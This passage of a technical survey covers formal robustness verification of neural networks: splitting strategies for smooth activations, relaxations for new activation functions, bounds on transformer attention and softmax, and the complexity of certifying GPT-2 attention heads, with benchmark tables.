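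Halving the width of each piece divides the error bound by four but never brings it to zero. To guarantee an error below one millionth for a sigmoid over a range of width 2, a verifier needs about 220 equal pieces, whereas a ReLU can be represented exactly with only two. Because each neuron can be split into so many pieces, it matters a great deal which neurons a verifier splits and where.

### How GenBaB chooses its splits

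GenBaB, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced for general nonlinearities, is now part of α,β-CROWN. It first tries linear bound propagation alone and splits the problem into cases only if that fails. It then repeatedly takes a case it has not yet verified and chooses which neuron's input range to split and where to split it.

The only sensible place to split a ReLU's range is zero, but the best place to split a curved activation's range depends on the curve's shape and the range itself, and the midpoint is often a poor choice. Before verification starts, GenBaB therefore takes each range in a fine grid of possible ranges and finds the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. It saves these points in a lookup table and later uses the entry closest to the neuron's actual range. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid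 network and 112 seconds for a sine network, and the same table works for all inputs.

The other choice is which neuron to split. Computing the full new bound for every candidate would be too slow, so GenBaB estimates it. During the initial attempt, it saves a lower and an upper line for each neuron as a function of the network's input. To score a possible split, it recomputes only the lines for the operations directly after that neuron, which gives a bound on h in terms of the neuron's value. It then substitutes the saved lines, skipping the layers in between. The result is a linear function of the input, and its minimum over the perturbation set is quick to compute. GenBaB splits the neuron with the best score, and the search continues as in ordinary branch and bound. An older scoring rule, designed for ReLUs, goes back only one layer and ignores the remaining coefficients.

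Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and allowed every input value to change by one brightness step. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, because ordinary networks are too fragile to verify under changes of this size. They removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 for each network. The table shows how many of these images α,β-CROWN verified within 300 seconds each. A 4×100 network has four layers of 100 units. "Simple splitting" means the older scoring rule with splits in the middle.

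| Network | No splitting | Simple splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine 4×100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| Sine 4×200 | 2 | 8 | 35 |
| Sine 4×500 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| GELU 4×100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| GELU 4×200 | 33 | 54 | 65 |
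| GELU 4×500 | 27 | 39 | 39 |

The largest gain was on the smallest sine network, from 4 to 60 proofs. The choice of neuron alone raised the number to 56. The lookup table mattered more for the smallest GELU network, where it added 8 proofs. On the widest GELU network, GenBaB did no better than simple splitting. These figures leave out all the easy images, so they are not certified accuracies.

Splitting helped less on some older networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On a six-layer sigmoid network, it raised the number of proofs from 62 to 71 out of 100 images, at most 93 of which were provable. On a nine-layer sigmoid network and a six-layer tanh network, it added no proofs. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose, possibly because nobody had trained these networks for robustness. They also noticed that the developers of another tool, Marabou, had mistakenly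 reported 96 proofs on the nine-layer network, where an attack shows that at most 92 of the properties can be true.

GenBaB can also split products and other operations with several inputs, including those in vision transformers. One benchmark combines a network that plans the output of power plants with equations that use sines, squares and products to check the plan. Splitting raised the number of instances proved from 16 to 22 out of 23, and the remaining instance has a counterexample. Splitting only the ReLUs gave 21 proofs, so the other operations added little to the difficulty here.

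### The same controller with three activation functions

*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct comparison. A control barrier function assigns each state of a machine a number, which is positive inside a supposedly safe region and zero at its edge. Verifying the function means proving that the region contains no dangerous state and that at every point on the edge, some control action keeps the machine inside. Zhang and colleagues trained such functions as networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, using ReLU, sigmoid or tanh.

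Verifying the ReLU version took 15 seconds for a simple mathematical system with two variables and 273 seconds for a drone avoiding a tree. In both cases, verification of the sigmoid and tanh versions had not finished after three hours. For one spacecraft approaching another, verifying the ReLU version took almost four hours, and the solvers for smooth networks could not handle the problem directly.

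The verification method differed as well as the activation function. For the ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues used their own method, which lists the linear regions along the edge (58 in the first case and 1,324 in the second) and checks each region and each place where regions meet. For the sigmoid and tanh networks, they used two general-purpose solvers, dReal and Z3. These solvers also failed on ReLU networks of the same size, with time limits of three hours in the first case and six in the second. The experiment therefore shows the value of a specialised method that only works when there are linear regions to list, but it doesn't show that smooth networks are harder for the same solver.

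The usual safety test also relies on the slope of the barrier function, and a ReLU network has no single slope where two linear pieces meet. Zhang and colleagues give the example 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which passes the test on every linear piece. But at the point (0, 1), the pieces on either side require opposite control actions, and the system leaves the safe region. Their method therefore has to check such points separately, which would be unnecessary for a smooth network.

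### Relaxations for new and learned curves

Deriving good upper and lower lines for a new activation function usually takes expert work. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, automate this with a method called SLiR. It picks a slope m and shifts the line up until it lies above the curve f over the whole range. The necessary offset is

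b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − mx for x between l and u.

The same procedure with a minimum gives the lower line. Any slope produces a valid bound, so SLiR can tune the slopes for the tightest result without proving soundness again at each step. For the sigmoid, the maximum is either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m, that is, where σ(x) = ½ ± √(¼ − m). GELU has no such formula, so SLiR first encloses it between piecewise linear functions and uses those to find the offset.

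Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN, which also tunes its lines, on MNIST networks with several activation functions. Neither method used splitting. The table shows how many of 100 images each method verified. "Possible" is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Activation | Possible | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish, x·σ(x) | 86 | 47 | 76 |
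| Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT, x·tanh(x) | 95 | 9 | 86 |

SLiR's gains over α-CROWN were large for functions that α-CROWN breaks into simpler operations and relaxes one by one. The gain was small for GELU, which has a hand-made relaxation in α-CROWN, and the two methods were nearly equal on separate sigmoid and tanh networks. Even with better bounding lines, SLiR verified only 21 of 60 possible images on the larger CIFAR-10 networks with GELU, and none of 56 with LiSHT.

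Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn their activation functions during training, so each unit can have a different curve. In *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) replace each curve with a piecewise linear function plus a bounded error. More pieces reduce the error but slow verification, so their method divides a fixed number of pieces among the units. It computes how each curve's error falls as pieces are added, estimates how strongly that error affects the output, and solves a knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit) to find the best allocation. Since sums of ReLUs can represent any piecewise linear function, the result is a ReLU network with a small, bounded error term at each unit.

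Schwartz and colleagues tested this on networks with 20 to about 22,000 parameters. For the largest of these, a weather model, the computed output range for small input changes was 0.51 wide with the optimised allocation and 0.72 wide when every unit received the same number of pieces. The equal allocation did no better there than plain intervals. On a network for a prosthetic device, the optimised allocation gave slightly wider bounds than the equal one. A network with 53,000 parameters exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem in almost every setting.

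The bounds in these tests are also not strictly proven, because the program measured each curve at 1,000 points and left out the correction for the curve's values between them. The researchers judged that correction negligible in the cases they examined by hand.

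## Bounding attention in small text and image transformers

Verifiers could not handle attention until 2020, partly because it multiplies quantities that both vary with the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended linear bound propagation to attention and tested it on small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative.

Shi and colleagues trained their models from scratch on two data sets: 560,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, and 67,349 sentences and phrases from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The models had one to three layers, four attention heads and 256 numbers per word, with ReLUs in the feed-forward parts. They classified about 91.5% of the Yelp reviews and 83% to 84% of the SST sentences correctly. The team left out the division in layer normalization, which made the bounds much tighter. They did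 not try large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

### Changing one word

A transformer first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. The embedding can change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can, but the word itself cannot. The perturbation set therefore contains every vector within a distance ε of one word's embedding, while the other words stay the same. A binary search finds the certified radius, which is the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the answer never changes.

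To see how far the verifier's radius might fall below the true one, the team also replaced the word with every other word in the vocabulary. The distance to the nearest replacement that changes the answer is an upper limit on the true radius. The table shows Euclidean distances averaged over all positions in ten sentences of at most 32 words.

| Model | Certified, intervals | Certified, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer | Linear bounds as share of limit |
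|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% |
| SST, 3 layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% |

If ε instead limits the change to each coordinate, as in most image benchmarks, the shares for the three-layer models fall to 3% on Yelp and 13% on SST. When two words could change at once, the certified radius for the three-layer Yelp model was 0.035 on sentences of at most 16 words. There is no upper limit to compare this radius with, because trying every pair of replacement words would take too long.

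The gap in the table may exaggerate how loose the bounds are, because a vector that matches no word might change the answer at a shorter distance than any real word does, and the search through the vocabulary would miss it. This also limits what the proofs mean for text. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that a ball around an embedding may contain few meaningful words. A proof that covers every vector in the ball can therefore fail to cover any synonyms of the original word.

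A small radius for a word suggests that the answer is sensitive to that word. In each of 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues picked the word with the smallest radius relative to the length of its embedding, then checked how far people's rating of that word was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradient, a standard measure of sensitivity. For the words with the largest relative radius, the average was 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the words with the smallest gradient. In the Yelp examples, most of the words with the largest relative radius were full stops and "the".

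### Planes above and below a product

For attention, linear bound propagation needs linear bounds on two kinds of product: queries times keys, and softmax weights times values.

Suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y lies between l₂ and u₂. Then x − l₁ and y − l₂ are both at least zero, so their product is too. Multiplying out gives a lower bound on xy, and doing the same with x − l₁ and u₂ − y gives an upper bound:

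xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂

The graph of xy is a saddle-shaped surface, and these bounds are flat planes below and above it. The lower plane's error is (x − l₁)(y − l₂), which is zero along two sides of the rectangle of possible values and grows to the product of the rectangle's side lengths at the opposite corner. The average error is a quarter of that product. Shi and colleagues prove that no other plane below the surface has a smaller average error, and likewise for the upper plane.

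Suppose, for example, that a query and a key both equal the same input t, which lies between 1 and 2, and a later layer subtracts 3t from their product. The result, t² − 3t, lies between −2.25 and −2. Interval arithmetic bounds the product between 1 and 4 and 3t between 3 and 6, so it can only place the result between −5 and 1. The planes give tighter bounds. The upper plane gives t² ≤ 3t − 2, so the result is at most −2, which is the true maximum. The lower plane gives t² ≥ 2t − 1, so the result is at least −t − 1, which is never below −3. This bound is looser than the true minimum of −2.25 but much tighter than −5.

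An attention score is a sum of many such products. In the 2020 models, four heads share 256 dimensions, so each score sums 64 products, each with its own error. The verifier replaces every product with the planes that bound it, then replaces the queries and keys with the linear bounds it already has for them. Where a plane has a negative coefficient on a query or key, the verifier uses that variable's upper bound to get a lower bound on the score, and its lower bound to get an upper bound. The resulting bounds on the score are linear functions of the embeddings that can change.

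### Softmax in four steps

The 2020 method breaks softmax into simple operations and bounds them one at a time. The first is the exponential of each score. Its curve bends upwards, so the straight line joining the ends of the range lies above it and any tangent lies below. The tangent at the middle of the range would usually be the natural choice. However, softmax later divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the lower bound must stay above zero. The tangent at a point d is

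eᵈ(s − d + 1),

which is positive at the left end l of the range only if d is less than l + 1. For ranges wider than about 2, the method therefore moves the tangent point left from the middle to just below l + 1.

The second step adds up the lines for all the exponentials. The third bounds the reciprocal of the sum, again with a straight line above and a tangent below. The fourth multiplies each exponential by the reciprocal, using the planes for xy. This gives linear bounds on the attention weights. The verifier then uses the planes again to bound the products of weights and values, and adds the results over all positions.

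The steps above can give very loose bounds even in a tiny case. Suppose a word attends to two positions, and the first score s lies between −1 and 1 while the second is always 0. The weight of the first position is eˢ/(eˢ + 1), which lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The steps above give it an upper bound of about 2.7, although no softmax weight can exceed 1. Part of the error comes from the tangent, which gives the exponential a lower bound of 0.01 although it is never below 0.37, so the reciprocal of the sum appears to reach 0.99. The rest comes from the final product, which multiplies the largest exponential by the largest reciprocal. The reciprocal is actually smallest when the exponential is largest, because that exponential is part of the sum.

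The exact range of an attention weight is easy to compute from intervals on the scores, but the range alone doesn't capture how the weight depends on the input, which is needed for later layers.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

When a plane bounds the product of two variables, its error grows with the width of one variable's range times the width of the other's. If loose bounds in one layer double the ranges of both the queries and the keys in the next, the error in each of their products is four times as large. The wider score ranges make the exponentials harder to bound, and the resulting attention weights multiply values whose ranges have also grown.

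On Yelp, the radius certified with interval bounds falls by a factor of about 1,400 between one and two layers, and by another factor of 300 when a third is added. With linear bounds, it falls only by a factor of three and then two. The nearest word that changes the answer stays at a distance of about 1.0 to 1.1 at all three depths, so the decline probably comes mainly from the verifier rather than from deeper models being more fragile.

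The direction in which a verifier carries bounds through the network affects how tight they are and how much computation they take. CROWN's backward pass lets positive and negative weights cancel before it adds up the errors. Working forwards takes less computation but loses much of this cancellation. In a transformer, the backward method has to track how every position affects every other, so the number of matrices it computes grows with the square of the text's length. The forward method only needs to track the words that can change. Shi and colleagues combined the two, working forwards inside attention and backwards elsewhere.

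On Yelp, with models a quarter as wide, working only forwards gave an average radius of 0.599 in 12 seconds, and working only backwards gave 0.947 in 140 seconds. Combining the two gave 0.946 in 26 seconds, nearly the same radius as working only backwards in less than a fifth of the time.

### Better shapes and better softmax bounds

Later methods tried to reduce the errors at different points. DeepT, which Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a central value plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Adding or subtracting quantities that share an unknown keeps track of it exactly, but products and softmax still need approximations. DeepT also allows joint limits on several unknowns, which suits perturbation sets defined by Euclidean distance.

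Two other groups worked on softmax itself. In 2023, Dennis Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds for the whole function, convex below and concave above, which avoids treating the exponential and its sum separately. GaLileo, a 2024 method by Yunruo Zhang and colleagues, provides linear bounds for functions of several variables, including softmax. An exact method exists for transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax, but Liu and colleagues describe it as less scalable.

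In the GenBaB paper, Shi and colleagues compared Wei's method with α,β-CROWN on three of Wei's networks, each with a single attention layer. The task was to classify 500 handwritten digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.02. "Possible" is the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Network | Possible | Wei's softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
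| Small | 463 | 406 | 444 | 450 |
| Medium | 479 | 358 | 388 | 455 |
| Big | 482 | 206 | 176 | 232 |

α,β-CROWN outperformed Wei's bounds on the two smaller networks even without splitting the problem into cases. On the largest network, it needed splitting to outperform them, and more than half of the possible images remained unproved.

### Mixing two planes

The planes for xy offer another way to tighten the bounds. The derivation above used the lower end of x's range, but the upper end gives a second pair of planes:

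xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂

xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂

These have the same average error as the first pair, which the 2020 method always used. But two planes that are equally good for one product can affect the final margin very differently. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so a verifier can mix the planes in whatever proportion works best.

In the example with t between 1 and 2, the second lower plane gives t² ≥ 4t − 4, so the lower bound on t² − 3t is again −3. An equal mix of the two lower planes gives t² ≥ 3t − 2.5, which raises the bound to −2.5, closer to the true minimum of −2.25.

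α,β-CROWN has tuned such mixtures since the work on GenBaB. Liu and colleagues reach the same family of planes by a different route in their method BuFFeT. If a and b are the two upper planes, the tightest combination is the smaller of the two at each point, which equals

a − ReLU(a − b).

This has a kink, so it is no longer a plane. Replacing ReLU(z) with its lower bound αz, where α lies between 0 and 1, gives (1 − α)a + αb, a mixture of the two planes. Every α in this range gives a sound bound, so BuFFeT can adjust all the α values with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train networks, and stop as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

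Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, eight heads and a width of 512, again without the division in normalization. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers and 12 heads. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, changing one word at a time and measuring distance as the sum of the changes to all coordinates. With one layer, the certified radii were close to those of the 2020 method. In the best cases, they were 3.6 times as large with six layers and 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. BuFFeT certified a smaller radius than the 2020 method on only one task.

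For the six-layer SST model, BuFFeT took an average of 974 seconds to find a radius, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method. On one Yelp problem that the 2020 method could not prove, the margin became positive only after about 800 rounds of tuning. Liu and colleagues did not compare BuFFeT with α,β-CROWN, which already tuned the same planes, so the results show that mixing planes helps, but not that BuFFeT improves on the strongest existing tool.

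A faster version of BuFFeT chooses one of the two planes for each product instead of mixing them. It took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the 2020 method and raised the radius by up to 1.8 times, though it did worse on a few tasks. Its rule compares how far a − b can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. If the query and key can take any combination of values in their ranges, both distances equal the product of the ranges' widths, so the rule can favour one plane only if the verifier also accounts for how the query and key vary together.

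In a smaller test on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues combined BuFFeT with Wei's softmax bounds. At a fixed radius, the softmax bounds alone improved the lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT alone by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. As expected, the two methods address different errors, but neither helps much at this depth.

### Splitting cases in vision transformers

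A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch like a word. In the GenBaB experiments, Shi and colleagues trained four such networks on CIFAR-10, with one or two layers and three or six heads. They used the same perturbations and time limit as in their tests of smooth activations, and again removed easy and impossible images, which left between 67 and 92 images per network.

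| Layers and heads | Images | DeepT | α,β-CROWN, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting into cases made far more difference here than any change to the bounds. Almost all of the gain came from splitting the ReLUs in the feed-forward parts. Splitting the products, exponentials and other operations as well added only one or two proofs per network. DeepT was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it does not split and was tested only on images that plain CROWN had already failed to verify.

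The formula for the plane's error suggests that splitting is less effective for products than for ReLUs. One split makes the bounds on a ReLU exact, but halving the range of one factor in a product only halves the error of its planes. Halving both ranges divides the error by four but creates four cases. A single attention score contains many products, so removing their errors this way takes a great many splits.

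Results on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input in steps, also suggest that products are the main obstacle. LSTMs use sigmoids, tanh and products but no ReLUs. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, splitting raised the number of proofs only from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 images each. This evidence is weak because the networks differ in other ways too.

Multiplication also increases the memory and time GenBaB needs to prepare its table of good split points. The table takes about 4 megabytes for functions of one variable but 800 megabytes for multiplication, even with a coarser grid. Building it took 746 seconds for a vision transformer, about 15 times as long as for a sigmoid network.

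### Transformers in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team turned this work into a benchmark for VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues describe its two vision transformers, which have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The images are 32 pixels wide, so the first network divides each image into only four patches and the second into 16. The team trained both networks on images altered to mislead them, and also rewarded the second for tight interval bounds. Each network comes with 100 images. Each value in an image may change by one brightness step, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image.

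This benchmark was in the extended track in 2025. Of the seven tools in the final results, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT list it as a benchmark they entered. The proposers had again removed the easy images and nearly all those with counterexamples, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether a tool reports false proofs.

Another benchmark uses networks, some of which contain vision transformers, that generate a picture of a car at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A verifier can therefore split the input space directly, as it can for ACAS Xu.

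For text, the competition avoids verifying a transformer. Its sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, uses a transformer called Sentence-BERT to turn sentences into vectors, which a small ReLU network then classifies. One of the benchmark's two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The proposers reworded each relevant sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors. The verifier must prove that the ReLU network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The box contains the vectors of real rewordings, which a ball around a single word's embedding may not. But the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, so a new rewording could produce a vector outside the box, where the proof gives no guarantee.

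The six-layer model of Liu and colleagues appears to be the largest text transformer, by number of weights, with a published proof covering every step from the word embeddings to the answer. Its layers contain roughly 9 million weights, compared with about 85 million in those of the smallest GPT-2. The proofs allow only one word's embedding to change, and the model has only two possible answers.

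## One attention head of GPT-2: what makes it hard

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. One head is small enough to analyse exactly, so it is a good place to find out why bounds on attention are so loose. Two papers disagree about the cause. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) names softmax attention as the reason transformers are harder to verify than other networks. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) argues that the difficulty comes from multiplying a query by a key when both can vary, and that softmax is the easy part. Liu and colleagues also see the products in attention as the main obstacle.

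Both papers look at a head's output along one direction, for example its contribution to the margin between two possible next words. Let cⱼ be the output if position j received all the attention, let sⱼ be its attention score, and let yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). With n positions, the output is

(c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ).

This is the average of the numbers cⱼ, weighted by softmax.

### Solving the softmax step exactly

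A verifier usually has an interval for each score. Rezazadeh and Davoodi find the exact minimum of the output when the numbers cⱼ are fixed and each score can vary independently within its interval.

The first step is to show that the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its interval. If all scores but one stay fixed, the output has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where only y varies. Its slope has the same sign as cD − A, which does not depend on y, so the output is lowest at one end of y's interval. With n scores, this leaves 2ⁿ combinations of ends to check.

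A second argument reduces these to n + 1. If ρ is the minimum output, the sum of (cⱼ − ρ)yⱼ over all positions is zero at the minimum and cannot be negative anywhere else, so each term must be as small as possible at the minimum. A position therefore has its highest score if cⱼ is below ρ and its lowest if cⱼ is above ρ. Since ρ is not known in advance, the algorithm sorts the cⱼ in increasing order, uses running sums to compute the output for each of the n + 1 places where the scores can switch from highest to lowest, and keeps the smallest output.

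Suppose the cⱼ are 0, 1 and 3, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Each yⱼ then lies between 1 and e, and there are four candidates:

| Positions with the high score | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| First | 4/(e + 2) ≈ 0.848 |
| First and second | (e + 3)/(2e + 1) ≈ 0.888 |
| All three | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |

The exact minimum is about 0.848. Bounding each attention weight separately gives a much looser bound. Each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576, and setting every weight to its lower limit gives 0.155 × (0 + 1 + 3), or about 0.621. Requiring the weights to add up to one raises the bound only to 0.735. That bound combines the highest possible first weight with the lowest possible third weight, which cannot occur together because the highest first weight requires the second score to be 0 and the lowest third weight requires it to be 1.

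No sound method that uses only the cⱼ and the score intervals can give a better bound than this algorithm, because the intervals allow every combination of scores, including the one that attains the minimum.

### Gains on image classifiers

Rezazadeh and Davoodi built this step into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN. CROWN supplies the score intervals and a lower bound on each cⱼ, which also depends on the input. They tested it on small handwritten-digit classifiers, each with one attention layer and a linear output layer. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, so patches of 7 by 7 pixels give 16 tokens and patches of 4 by 4 give 49. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each verifier proved robust.

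| Task | Largest pixel change | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are large when the classifier only has to tell the digit 0 from 1. With ten digits, the verifier must rule out nine wrong digits instead of one, and both methods fail on most images. A fuller transformer block classifies pictures of clothing with 70.8% accuracy. For pixel changes of up to 0.02, using the better of the two bounds for each wrong class raised its certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%.

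Vertex-CROWN also did well against slower methods on some small synthetic attention blocks. In one set of 24 problems, it proved 15, taking about 0.03 seconds each. α-CROWN proved 12, as did branch and bound with a limit of ten minutes per problem. On a block with several heads and a residual connection, however, Vertex-CROWN proved less than α-CROWN at the smaller of two perturbation sizes (34% against 41%) and more at the larger (16% against 7%).

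Rezazadeh and Davoodi also measured how much of the looseness came from softmax. On tiny examples with a single query, replacing Wei's softmax bounds with the exact solution raised the lower bound by 0.048 on average, which left it 0.205 below the true minimum. Bounding the values separately from the scores caused 0.157 of the remaining gap, and treating the scores as independent caused the rest. Softmax therefore caused less than a fifth of the total error in these examples.

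### What is easy and what is hard

Ataei asks how hard it is to compute a head's exact worst-case output, depending on what can vary. The results form a map:

| What can vary | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Scores, each within its own interval | Fast, by sorting |
| Keys and values in boxes or ellipsoids, with a fixed query | Fast |
| Every word, including the query, from a list of candidates | Fast |
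| The query and one key, each in a box | NP-hard |
| The same, when the score can move by between 1.12 and 2 | NP-hard even to approximate closely |

The first row is the Vertex-Softmax problem. Its fast solution supports Ataei's claim that softmax alone does not make the problem hard. But the two papers partly address different questions. A verifier can lose precision at a step that is easy to solve exactly if it uses a crude bound there.

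With a fixed query, each position's score and value depend only on that position's own vector. To check whether the output can exceed some number λ, we can multiply by the denominator and check whether the sum of yⱼ(cⱼ − λ) can be positive. Each term involves a different vector, so we can maximise the terms separately and add the maxima. The total falls as λ rises and reaches zero exactly when λ equals the worst-case output. For a GPT-2 head, finding this λ takes a median of 0.13 seconds.

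The same method works when each word can be replaced by synonyms from a list. Ten words with ten candidates each give ten billion sentences, but the query depends on only one of the words, so it has only ten possible values. Fixing the query to each value in turn gives ten problems that can each be solved quickly. The method covers heads in the first layer, where each vector depends on a single word and its position. In later layers, each vector already mixes information from several words.

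The exact solution does not extend far beyond one head. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether any prompt in a given set can make a model reveal a secret. With a fixed query and a finite vocabulary, exact certification takes polynomial time for a one-head model, but it becomes coNP-complete with two heads, or with two attention layers of one head each. Two heads produce a sum of two fractions with different denominators, so the problem no longer splits into one term per position.

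The problem is already hard for one head if the query and a key can both vary. Ataei proves this by reduction from maximum cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The key has one coordinate for each point, 1 for one group and −1 for the other. For each edge, the query-key matrix has two rows, which subtract the endpoints' coordinates in opposite orders. The query has one coordinate for each row, either 1 or −1. With the best choice of query, an edge adds 4 to the product of query and key if its endpoints are in different groups, and 0 otherwise. The largest product is therefore four times the maximum cut.

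The attention score is this product divided by a constant. The score is linear in each coordinate separately, so coordinates between −1 and 1 cannot produce a larger score than coordinates of exactly −1 or 1. The head also attends to one other position, whose score is always 0. The value is fixed at 1 for the first position and 0 for the other, which makes the output the sigmoid of the first position's score. The sigmoid increases with the score, so finding the maximum output also solves the maximum cut problem.

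Approximating the answer is also hard. When the score can move by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always approximate the answer to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP. Such a method would approximate the size of a graph's maximum cut to within a factor better than 16/17, which Johan Håstad proved is NP-hard.

As with ReLU networks, this hardness concerns the worst case. The proofs also need the vectors to vary in boxes, whose corners represent the possible cuts. Ataei uses balls in the GPT-2 experiments, and the difficulty for balls is unknown except in simple cases.

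### Keeping scores and values together

The fast methods based on score intervals can overestimate a head's output because they bound scores and values separately. Ataei shows this with two keys. As the first key varies, its score rises from −0.25 to 0.25 while its value falls from 1 to −1. The second key always has a score of 0 and a value of −1. The head's largest output is about −0.12, which occurs when the first key has its highest value and its lowest attention weight. These methods combine the highest value with the highest weight, which gives an upper bound of about 0.12.

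If the first key varies less, this error and the real movement of the output shrink in proportion, so the error remains roughly the same share of that movement, however small the perturbation. Ataei calls such a bound first-order accurate. The error of a second-order accurate bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving the perturbation divides the error by four and halves its share of the output's movement.

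To get second-order accuracy, Ataei bounds the whole head at once. Let aⱼ be the attention weight of position j and let tⱼ be its logarithm, so that aⱼ = exp(tⱼ). A convex relaxation cannot require this equality, because the points on a curve do not form a convex set. It can require

exp(tⱼ) ≤ aⱼ ≤ ℓⱼ(tⱼ),

where ℓⱼ is the straight line joining the ends of the exponential curve over the range of tⱼ. The lower bound is exact, and the error of the upper one shrinks with the square of the range's width, as it does for the sigmoid and other smooth curves.

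The relaxation treats the products differently. It puts the number 1 and all the varying quantities (the changes to each vector and the attention weights) into one list and creates a new variable for the product of every pair. For an actual input, these products form a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the list, computed from the matrix entries, is zero or more. The relaxation keeps this condition but does not require the matrix to come from a single input. The attention scores and the output are linear in the new variables, so a solver can find the largest output the relaxation allows in polynomial time. The same matrix contains both the query-key products and the products of weights and values, so the condition limits how they can vary together. On the example with two keys, the relaxation gives the exact answer up to the solver's precision.

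Ataei proves that the relaxation is second-order accurate for both balls and boxes, and that this is the best order it can achieve in general. In the example that shows this, the query is fixed and the error comes from the straight line above the exponential, so softmax adds some error. Splitting the score ranges into smaller cases removes that error. The rest of the proven error bound comes from the query-key products and is zero if the query is fixed.

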